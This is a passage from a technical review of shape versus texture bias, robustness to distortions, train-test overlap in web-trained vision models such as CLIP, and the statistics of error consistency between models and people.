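For video models, the closest evidence concerns robustness, which may not track shape bias. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares encoders of about 300 million parameters each, some trained to predict a compressed representation of missing video and others trained on different objectives. The encoders trained to predict compressed representations formed a distinct group on all five sets of tests. Two models from different groups had both learned from large, varied video collections, so the quantity of data is unlikely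 to explain the split, although their data were not the same.

### Imitating infant vision

Lu and colleagues raised shape bias further than Hermann and colleagues had, also without adding images. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their sight takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues used studies of human vision to derive curves for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour from birth to age 25. They degraded the training images to match, so that the network "aged" by about two months with each epoch, or pass through the training set. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they separated each image into coarse and fine patterns and removed patterns fainter than a threshold that changed with age. They ran all tests on ordinary sharp images.

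With 1.5 million training images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Of three versions of the infant-like training, the mildest raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle version raised shape bias to 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 90%. The researchers chose these versions after trying many settings on a smaller dataset, which could have inflated the results, but the gains carried over to the larger dataset and to ImageNet. The middle version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures and two self-supervised methods.

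Blur contributed less than earlier work on infant-like training had suggested. Training that imitated only how infants' visual sharpness develops gave a shape bias of 41%, while imitating only how their contrast sensitivity develops gave 73%. Lu and colleagues explain that removing faint patterns removes mostly texture and tends to leave an object's overall structure intact. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the difference is large.

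The order of the images matters too. In a control experiment, a network saw the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. It made fewer shape choices and more texture choices than the network that saw them in order of age, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The method therefore differs from ordinary augmentation, which mixes all its alterations throughout training.

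Lu and colleagues also tested whether their networks recognise shapes better when no object texture competes with them, using 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a familiar shape. Their strongest network, trained on ImageNet, named 36% of the shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 named 9%, and one trained on repainted pictures named 14%, despite its high shape bias. The infant-like training therefore seems to teach networks something about whole shapes that training on repainted pictures does not.

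*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the idea to self-supervised training on videos of objects. Limiting colour, sharpness and timing to resemble infant vision made the models more robust to corrupted images.

### Language supervision

CLIP models usually have a higher shape bias than networks trained on labels. In the matched comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues, CLIP's shape bias was 7 points higher for the transformer and 12 points higher for the convolutional network. But the CLIP models had trained on nearly 30 times as many images, and only the label-trained models had finished their training on ImageNet. Either difference could explain the gap.

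Tu and colleagues provide better evidence that the objective matters. They fine-tuned trained CLIP models on ImageNet, meaning that they trained them further on this smaller dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning switches the objective from matching images with text to standard classification. Contrastive fine-tuning uses the same photographs but keeps the image-text objective, with text made from the category names.

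| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.5% | 40.1% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered shape bias by 13 to 17 points, while contrastive fine-tuning lowered it by less than 3. ImageNet's photographs alone therefore do not make CLIP rely on texture. Tu and colleagues think that keeping images and text aligned preserves the shape bias. But contrastive fine-tuning may also change the network less, because it continues a task the network already does well. Comparing networks that had changed by equal amounts would help separate the two explanations.

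CLIP shifts from texture towards shape during its original training. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested one CLIP model at successive points from random initialization to epoch 65. For each cue-conflict image, they checked whether the model matched it more closely with a caption naming the shape or one naming the texture. Texture bias was strong early on and then gradually declined, while the model became more accurate and more robust to noise.

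Over the same period, the model became less like people in another respect. Its measure of how much a distortion changes an image agreed best with people's ratings of image quality early in training, then agreed less and less. This agreement and texture bias rose and fell together across training, with a correlation of 0.85. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that the model first learns local visual features, which are useful for judging image quality, and later more abstract ones. They followed only one model, and several things change at once during training, so the correlation does not establish that one change causes the other.

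Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether language can help without any image-text pairs. They trained networks on small labelled datasets and added information from a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. Their explicit method starts from a written description of each class and adds a second term to the penalty:

penalty = classification penalty + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

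Here N is the number of images in a batch, S_v holds the similarities between the network's representations of those images, S_l holds the similarities between the descriptions of their classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" are similar, this penalty pushes the network to represent cats and dogs similarly. The implicit method passes the image features through part of the language model before the classifier, without adding a penalty.

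Explicit and implicit guidance both shifted answers from texture towards shape on a new set of cue-conflict images. They also made the networks rely less on shortcuts, but did not eliminate the problem. In one dataset, most training pictures showed waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. An ordinary network correctly classified 12.5% of waterbirds shown against land, compared with 18.2% for a network with explicit guidance and 20.2% for one with implicit guidance.

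The explicit method gives cleaner evidence that language helps, because it changes only the objective. The implicit method also adds layers and uses a different optimization procedure, either of which might have contributed to its results.

### Steering vision-language models with prompts

Vision-language models connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that can answer questions about the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked a range of these models to classify cue-conflict images by choosing a category from a list. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Most had a higher shape bias than a widely used CLIP encoder, which scored roughly 60%.

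Connecting a language model to a vision encoder can change whether shape or texture prevails, but it does not reliably favour shape. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 models with their own encoders, and 5 had a higher shape bias than their encoder while 6 had a lower one. Only 4 of the differences were statistically significant, 2 in each direction. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that adding a language model tends to favour shape.

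The changes suggest that the encoder passes on both cues and that the language model helps determine which one decides the answer. The three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely almost always answered with either the shape or the texture category, with near-total confidence. In one of these models, the two most probable answers included both categories only 17.7% of the time, so the losing cue usually did not even come second. This resembles what Hermann and colleagues found in ImageNet networks, where shape information was present but the last stages made little use of it.

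The wording of a prompt can also change a model's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy, by asking it to identify shape or texture and by having another language model search for more effective prompts. They searched for prompts on the test images, so the range might be smaller on new images. Prompts were better at increasing texture choices than shape choices, and neutral prompts often gave much the same result as prompts that asked for shape. People's shape bias also fell when researchers told them to go by texture, but only to about 70%.

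A shape bias measured with one prompt therefore partly reflects the prompt. Rewording the question does not change the model's parameters, so a shift of more than 20 points must come from how the model uses visual information it already has.

### What each cause contributes

The most nearly controlled comparisons give the following effects on shape bias, rounded to whole percentages.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Shape bias | Source |
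|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 images to 1.5 million | ResNet-50, label training | 32% to 34% | Lu and colleagues |
| Convolution to local attention | Data, labels, training settings | 23% to 20% | Hermann and colleagues |
| Labels to SimCLR | ResNet-50, images, augmentation | 40% to 37% | Hermann and colleagues |
| Standard crops to full augmentation and longer training | ResNet-50, images, labels | 20% to 62% | Hermann and colleagues |
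| Ordinary to infant-like images | ResNet-50, source images, labels | 34% to 70–90% | Lu and colleagues |
| Contrastive to ordinary fine-tuning | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet photographs | 56% to 40% | Tu and colleagues |

Changing how the training images look has the largest effect on shape bias. The choice of fine-tuning objective has a moderate effect on whether CLIP keeps its shape bias, while replacing labels with SimCLR under the same augmentation has little effect. Full vision transformers are more shape-biased than convolutional networks, but attention alone does not produce this difference. The effect of going from millions to billions of images remains unknown because no comparison here changes only the number of images.

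These results support the artifact view's claim that networks use texture because their training rewards it. They give weaker support to its prediction that broader training will remove shortcuts, because Hermann and colleagues and Lu and colleagues altered images in ways that made texture less useful, whereas a larger collection of photographs may leave texture just as useful. ViT-22B's score is consistent with the prediction, but most of the CLIP models here, some trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, scored between 45% and 65%, far below the human score of 96%.

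## Accuracy on distorted images and overlap with training data

Shape bias does not measure whether a network can still name objects in blurred, faded or noisy pictures. Models trained on far more data than ImageNet have matched human accuracy on such pictures, but their training sets may contain images with the same distortions.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets change the kind of picture, with one set each of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve each apply a distortion, usually at several strengths, such as blur, noise, low contrast, rotation, false colours or high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail.

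Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory room. The procedure was similar to that of the cue-conflict experiment, with each image visible for 200 milliseconds. Only four to ten people took part in each experiment, but each completed many trials under controlled conditions. Because they all saw the same images, individual errors can be compared as well as overall accuracy. The scores exclude undistorted images and any distortion so strong that people's average accuracy fell below 20%.

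The 52 models include 24 ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differ from these in training data, objective or architecture. The table lists a selection, with accuracy averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% |
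| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.28 million | 43.4% |

People average about 72% accuracy, so the top two models beat them and CLIP nearly matches them. People might do better with more time to look. They still lead on five of the image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. In all five, fine texture is missing or misleading, which fits the texture bias of ordinary networks.

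Larger training sets brought the biggest gains in accuracy, and most of the gain seems to come early. Among the three versions of ResNet-50 in the table, going from 1.28 million to 14 million images added almost 10 points, while going from 14 million to 940 million added about 2. This comparison is rough because the versions also differ in their labels and training methods. A statistical analysis of all 52 models confirmed the advantage of large datasets, but it grouped together all datasets larger than ImageNet, so it cannot show how much each further increase adds.

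Training on more images does not always make a model accurate on distorted ones. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, yet it did poorly on nearly all distorted images except high-pass ones. CLIP's labels also did not explain its success. When Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, the network was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50.

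Self-supervision made little difference. Only three of the eight self-supervised networks, all SimCLR models, stood out for their high accuracy on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Geirhos and colleagues found that supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations generalised just as well, so the advantage came from the augmentations rather than the objective. Hermann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about shape bias.

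### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

Augmentation can raise both shape bias and accuracy on distorted images, so one might cause the other. Geirhos and colleagues claimed this in their 2018 cue-conflict paper because training on repainted pictures had improved both.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tests this by training networks on edge maps, which are outline drawings computed from photographs. Training on edge maps raised shape bias but did not consistently improve accuracy on corrupted images. Training on repainted pictures did improve accuracy, perhaps because repainting is a useful augmentation that also raises shape bias as a side effect.

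Shape bias and robustness to distortion diverge more under adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s trained against attacks of increasing strength. Networks trained against stronger attacks had higher shape bias but were more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Average accuracy over the 17 sets fell only from 54.5% to 50.1%, but that average includes the cue-conflict images, on which adversarial training helps.

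*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) found the same pattern in more architectures. Adversarial training improved results on cue-conflict images but lowered accuracy under changes in contrast, rotation and noise. The drops were small for ResNets and largest for XCiT, a family of transformers. The XCiT models beat people on high-pass images by about 23% before adversarial training but did slightly worse than them afterwards.

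*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) is the broadest test of the link. It compares 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods, so neither architecture nor extra data can explain the differences between them. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted images and only a moderate one with accuracy on sketches, paintings and other renditions. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias and then fell. The best results on renditions and adversarial attacks came at a shape bias of about 50%.

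These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks had nearly identical training recipes, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Gavrikov and Keuper also report that a self-supervised ResNet-50 outside the 48, trained on 100 million additional photographs, generalised better than the standard network, although both had a shape bias of 21%. More data can therefore improve robustness without increasing shape bias.

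### Whether web data already contain the test images

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that Geirhos and colleagues designed their benchmark for networks trained on ImageNet. Researchers now also use it for models trained on web data. For example, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tests 31 models, including several versions of CLIP, on 14 of the benchmark's 17 image sets. The web contains many sketches, greyscale photographs and blurry snapshots. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP had trained on many cue-conflict images, but likely that it had trained on greyscale and low-contrast ones. High accuracy on such images could reflect familiarity rather than an ability to handle new kinds of image.

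Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked which part of CLIP's training makes it robust. A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too, so they measured effective robustness, which corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

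Here β gives the accuracy on the unusual images expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. A positive score means that the model's accuracy drops less than expected on the unusual images.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models to match these photographs with their text, and another to predict the photographs' category labels. The two sets had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

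They also did the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. They trained a SimCLR model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions clearly named a single ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs and changes to CLIP's prompts both gave little or no effective robustness.

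Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. They rule out the number of images as the cause because earlier studies found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The benchmark's finding about dataset size is consistent with this conclusion, because the benchmark measures plain accuracy and its larger datasets also contain different kinds of images.

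Fang and colleagues tested only natural changes, such as new backgrounds, viewpoints and drawing styles, and deliberately excluded artificial blur and noise. They also did not establish why the web images help. The reason could be the images' general variety, or just that they include images like those in the tests.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers some evidence on artificial corruptions, though it compares only four CLIP models, too few to settle the matter. The models were the same size but trained on different datasets. The one trained on several high-quality datasets performed best on corrupted images at every corruption strength, while training on a very large dataset with little quality control brought minimal benefit.

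### Removing familiar images from the training set

A direct way to test for overlap is to remove the suspect images and retrain the model. Two studies by largely the same group did this for CLIP and reached different conclusions.

In the first study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images. They started with about 200 million images from LAION and added ImageNet. For each test image, they used a CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining set was many times larger than ImageNet but contained no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet did.

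For a test made of sketches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million closely matching images from CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected from an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs. They concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. But many other sketches remained in the training data, and a model could still learn what sketches look like in general from drawings of other objects.

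The second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), closed this gap. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers on most of them to sort unlabelled images. With these classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned training set, or more than 11 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions.

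| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored that accuracy, so the loss came from the missing renditions rather than another side effect of the filtering. Models trained on 4 million to 57 million images showed a similar relative loss, which suggests that adding more natural images would not prevent it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image.

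That conclusion is broader than the study's own results support. On photographs with unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or objects, CLIP trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP generalises better when trained on many kinds of image than on fewer kinds or on natural images alone. Still, the second study shows that the first study's result for sketches depended heavily on the renditions left in its training data.

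### LAION-C

Instead of removing familiar images from the training set, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, made test images that are unlikely to exist on the web. They took ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, 273 per category, and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths each, which gives more than 130,000 images:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a different picture of similar average colour.
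- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and displaces its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C images differ more from web data than those in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. They easily found LAION images that resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, they used FID, a standard measure of distance, to compare the features a CLIP model extracts from each collection. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for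 ImageNet-C.

The models' lower accuracy is the weakest of these arguments, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard transformer would have to guess. The FID scores are better evidence, but they compare whole collections, so the training data could still contain a few similar images. A fine-tuning experiment adds indirect support. One large CLIP-based model averaged 57% accuracy on LAION-C, and 88% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on images with the same six distortions. If such images had been common in its original training data, its initial accuracy would probably have been much higher.

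Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2021 benchmark, so very brief viewing cannot explain their errors. They practised on distortions that were not in the test. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models. The table compares people with EVA-G, the transformer with the highest overall score, and a ResNet-50.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
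|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

EVA-G's lead over people comes almost entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, it does about as well as the average person and worse than the best person. The best person's average combines scores from different people, since each participant saw only two of the distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54% and 50%, between the average person and the best.

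Models can also score well without web data. A transformer trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K averaged 47.1%, the same as the average person. A transformer of the same size class that was first trained on LAION as a CLIP model averaged 36.4%. The second model used larger patches, which may have lowered its score, but the comparison shows that training on a huge web dataset does not guarantee robustness to new distortions.

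The training objective may explain part of the models' advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that models like EVA recognize covered objects well because they learned by filling in hidden parts of images. If so, Stickers and Geometric Shapes are more familiar to these models than they seem, even if no training image contained such patterns.

The models may also be using the background. At the highest strengths of Stickers and Geometric Shapes, more than 90% of the object is covered, yet some models still identify it. Li and colleagues think that these models pick up cues from the visible parts of the background. Relying on the background does not lower a model's score on LAION-C, because the test photographs come from ImageNet and keep the usual pairings of object and background. A model that used grass to recognise cows could score well on LAION-C and still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

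The models' errors also suggest nonhuman strategies. Their error consistency with people ranged from about 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's main text, though a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues note that this matches the range for older models and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike. But they collected only one human response per image, so they could not measure how well people agree with one another on LAION-C, and it is unclear how far the best models fall short of human agreement.

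### What remains of the overlap objection

The objection is strongest for sketches, paintings and other renditions, where removing similar kinds of images from the training data lowers CLIP's accuracy by more than half. High scores on the benchmark's sketches are therefore poor evidence that a web-trained model can handle new styles.

The effect of overlap is unknown for blur, noise and low contrast. Web datasets contain such images, but none of these studies removed them and retrained a model. Even the "natural images only" training set could include them, since its labelling rules allowed photographs with minor filters.

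On LAION-C, whose distortions are rare or absent on the web, the best models score more than three times as high as a ResNet-50. Overlap with training data cannot easily explain this gap, so modern models have become better at handling some unfamiliar images. Their larger training sets are only one possible reason.

This supports the artifact view's claim that varied training data remove particular failures. But the experiments with renditions suggest that the benefit is greatest for the kinds of image the data cover, so a model can still fail badly on kinds they leave out.

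## How error consistency is calculated and where it misleads

Suppose two observers look at the same 200 distorted images and each names 160 correctly. Both are 80% accurate, whether they missed the same 40 images or 40 entirely different ones. We would expect them to miss the same images if they recognise objects in the same way, so missing entirely different ones suggests that they rely on different features.

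*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to measure this overlap between people and networks. It built on the psychologist David Green's proposal in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict the response to each stimulus, not just the average response.

High error consistency does not prove that two observers use the same strategy, because they could make the same errors for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that take different steps but always produce the same sorted list.

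### Calculating kappa

The calculation needs only a record of which images each observer got right. Here is an invented example with one person, one model and 200 images:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Observed agreement is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong:

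observed = (130 + 20) / 200 = 0.75

Some of this agreement would occur even if their errors were unrelated. Expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, given their accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75:

expected = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare how different people rate the same cases:

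kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.29

In other words, the two agree on 20 more images than chance predicts, out of a possible 70 more.

The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers with unrelated errors and 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of images, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) note in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They also rewrite the formula for a model and a group of people:

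kappa = 2 × Cov(*m*, *p*) / (1 − expected)

Here *m* is 1 if the model gets an image right and 0 otherwise, *p* is the share of people who get that image right, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *m* and *p* tend to rise and fall together. Kappa therefore measures whether the model tends to fail on the images that people find hard, but it does not show why the model or people fail on them.

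This makes kappa sensitive to the choice of images. If half the images in a test were perfectly clear and half were pure noise, any two competent observers would get the clear ones right and guess at the rest. With 16 categories, their kappa would be 0.88, even if they recognised the clear images in completely different ways. The 2021 comparison of 52 models reduces this problem by calculating kappa separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaging the results.

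### How accuracy limits kappa

Two observers with different accuracies must disagree on some images. In the example, the person is right on ten more images than the model, so they disagree on at least ten. Geirhos and colleagues give the general limit:

highest possible agreement = 1 − |difference in accuracy|

Here that is 0.95, so kappa cannot exceed (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.86.

If exactly one observer is perfect, kappa is zero. A model that gets every image right agrees with the person only on the images the person gets right, so observed agreement equals the person's accuracy. Expected agreement also equals that accuracy, because the chance that both are wrong is zero. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They also point out that kappa is undefined if both observers are perfect, because the formula then divides zero by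 zero.

The cap on kappa becomes severe well before a model reaches perfect accuracy. The table shows the highest kappa a model can reach with a person who is right 72% of the time, the average human accuracy in the 2021 comparison.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0.45 |
| 56% | 0.66 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 |

These limits apply only roughly to the published scores, which average over conditions with very different accuracies. But they make the artifact and persistence views harder to test. A model with 95% accuracy could not reach an error consistency of 0.43 with people, the level people reach with one another, whatever features it used. If error consistency stops rising as training broadens, this may be because the models have become more accurate than people.

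Low accuracy can have the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet and found that their error consistency was close to zero on edge drawings and cue-conflict images but higher on silhouettes. They concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The accuracies they report for one of the networks, a ResNet-50, imply these limits:

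| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Cue-conflict images | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

ResNet-50's kappa on the cue-conflict images was 0.07, more than half the maximum its accuracy allowed. The difference in strategy is still real, since the network usually named the texture, which counts as an error here. But its accuracy already showed this difference, so the low kappa adds little further evidence.

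### Kappa as a share of copied responses

A kappa of 0.29 is hard to interpret by itself, so Klein and colleagues imagine that one observer sometimes copies the other. On a randomly chosen share *c* of the images, the second observer is right when the first is right and wrong when the first is wrong. On the rest, the two observers' successes and failures are independent.

If both have the same accuracy, kappa equals *c*. They always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the others, so

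observed = *c* + (1 − *c*) × expected

Substituting this into the formula for kappa gives *c*, the fraction copied. A kappa of 0.43 between two equally accurate people therefore means that they agree as often as if one had copied 43% of the other's successes and failures. The copying is hypothetical and is only a way to express the score as a more familiar quantity.

When accuracies differ, kappa is *c* multiplied by a correction factor *f*. For an observer with accuracy *a* whose responses the other observer copies,

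*f* = 2*a*(1 − *a*) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is the same whether the model copies the person or the person copies the model, but the share of copied responses differs. In the example with 200 images, a kappa of 0.29 corresponds to copying 31% of the responses if the model copies the person (*f* = 0.91) and 27% if the person copies the model (*f* = 1.07).

The factor can also make equally humanlike models look different. Suppose a person is 75% accurate and two models each copy 30% of that person's responses. If one model is 60% accurate and the other is 90% accurate, the first would get a kappa of 0.25 and the second 0.38.

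Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. The factor is then 1, and kappa equals the share copied from people, whatever the model's accuracy. Kappa is still capped, however, because a model with 90% accuracy can match a person with 50% accuracy on at most 60% of images, which limits kappa to 0.2. Comparing a model with people of similar accuracy is still safest.

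### How precise the scores are

Error consistency depends on individual images, so a few changed answers can move it noticeably, but many studies have reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They do this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

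In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, this interval is about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, where a trial is one response to one image. The gap between people and models in the 2021 comparison was roughly the same size. The invented example has only 200 trials, and a standard large-sample formula gives its kappa of 0.29 an interval of about 0.13 to 0.44, which includes both ResNet-50's 0.21 and the 0.43 between people.

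Estimates of kappa are especially unreliable when an observer is almost always right or almost always wrong. A small sample may then contain only correct answers or only errors from that observer. In either case the estimated kappa is zero, which pulls estimates below the true value.

The published benchmark scores are more precise than scores from a single experiment because they average over many conditions and several people. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the scores from the 2021 comparison by resampling the data and repeating the averaging each time. The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than any model is with people, still held. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

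The overall ranking was fairly stable. Its Kendall's tau correlation with the rankings from resampled data averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, which is the difference between the two shares.) The order of models that are far apart is therefore more trustworthy than the order of close ones.

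Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and includes error consistency as one of its measures. They found that any of the top ten models except the leader could be second best. This result is less direct because Brain-Score does not store the models' individual responses, so the researchers had to simulate them with the copying model and assume plausible accuracies.

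Two models can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. All the models see the same images, so an unusually hard sample may lower all their scores together. Athreya and Malladi point out that resampling the difference between two models compares them more precisely than checking whether their intervals overlap. Some pairs that look unresolved in the reanalysis might therefore differ reliably.

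For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. With 1,000 trials, the interval in the invented example would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.35. They also advise that people should be right half the time, which conflicts with the 75% target, so researchers have to compromise. The correction factor disappears at 50% accuracy but not at 75%, though participants may lose motivation if they fail on half the images.

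### Why a score can be low

Researchers usually want to know whether observers use different features, and a low kappa may mean that they do. For example, a network that relies on fur texture will struggle with blurred cats that people recognise from their outlines. But differences in accuracy also lower kappa, as the ResNet-50 example shows, and so do random lapses, such as a blink or a click on the wrong icon.

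Random slips can lower kappa even between two people with identical vision. If both fail on the same 20% of images and each also slips at random on 10% of the others, each is 72% accurate, but their kappa is only 0.64. If only 2% of the images were too hard for them, the same rate of slips would reduce kappa to 0.15. Longer viewing times would therefore not necessarily give a better comparison. Wolff and colleagues note that people would make fewer errors, but that a larger share of the remaining errors would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand.

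Lapses in attention can also raise kappa. If all participants see the images in the same order and tire towards the end, their errors will cluster on the same late images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant to prevent this.

Lapses also lower kappa between people, so researchers usually allow for them by comparing a model's kappa with the average between people. That average is uncertain. When Athreya and Malladi reanalysed ten people's answers to 80 silhouettes, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and averaged 0.49. With so few images, chance could explain much of that spread.

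Agreement between people is better understood as a baseline for models than as an upper bound, although *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* treats it as an upper bound. In the example with slips, a network with the same vision as the two people but no slips would have a kappa of 0.78 with each of them, higher than the 0.64 they have with each other. A model whose score equals the human average may therefore still miss something systematic in people's errors.

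The baseline also shows when a comparison between a model and people is uninformative. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* sorts distorted images by how much they reduce human accuracy. People did better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions. In the most extreme conditions, they were close to guessing and hardly agreed with one another about which images were hard, so a model's low kappa there is not evidence about its features.

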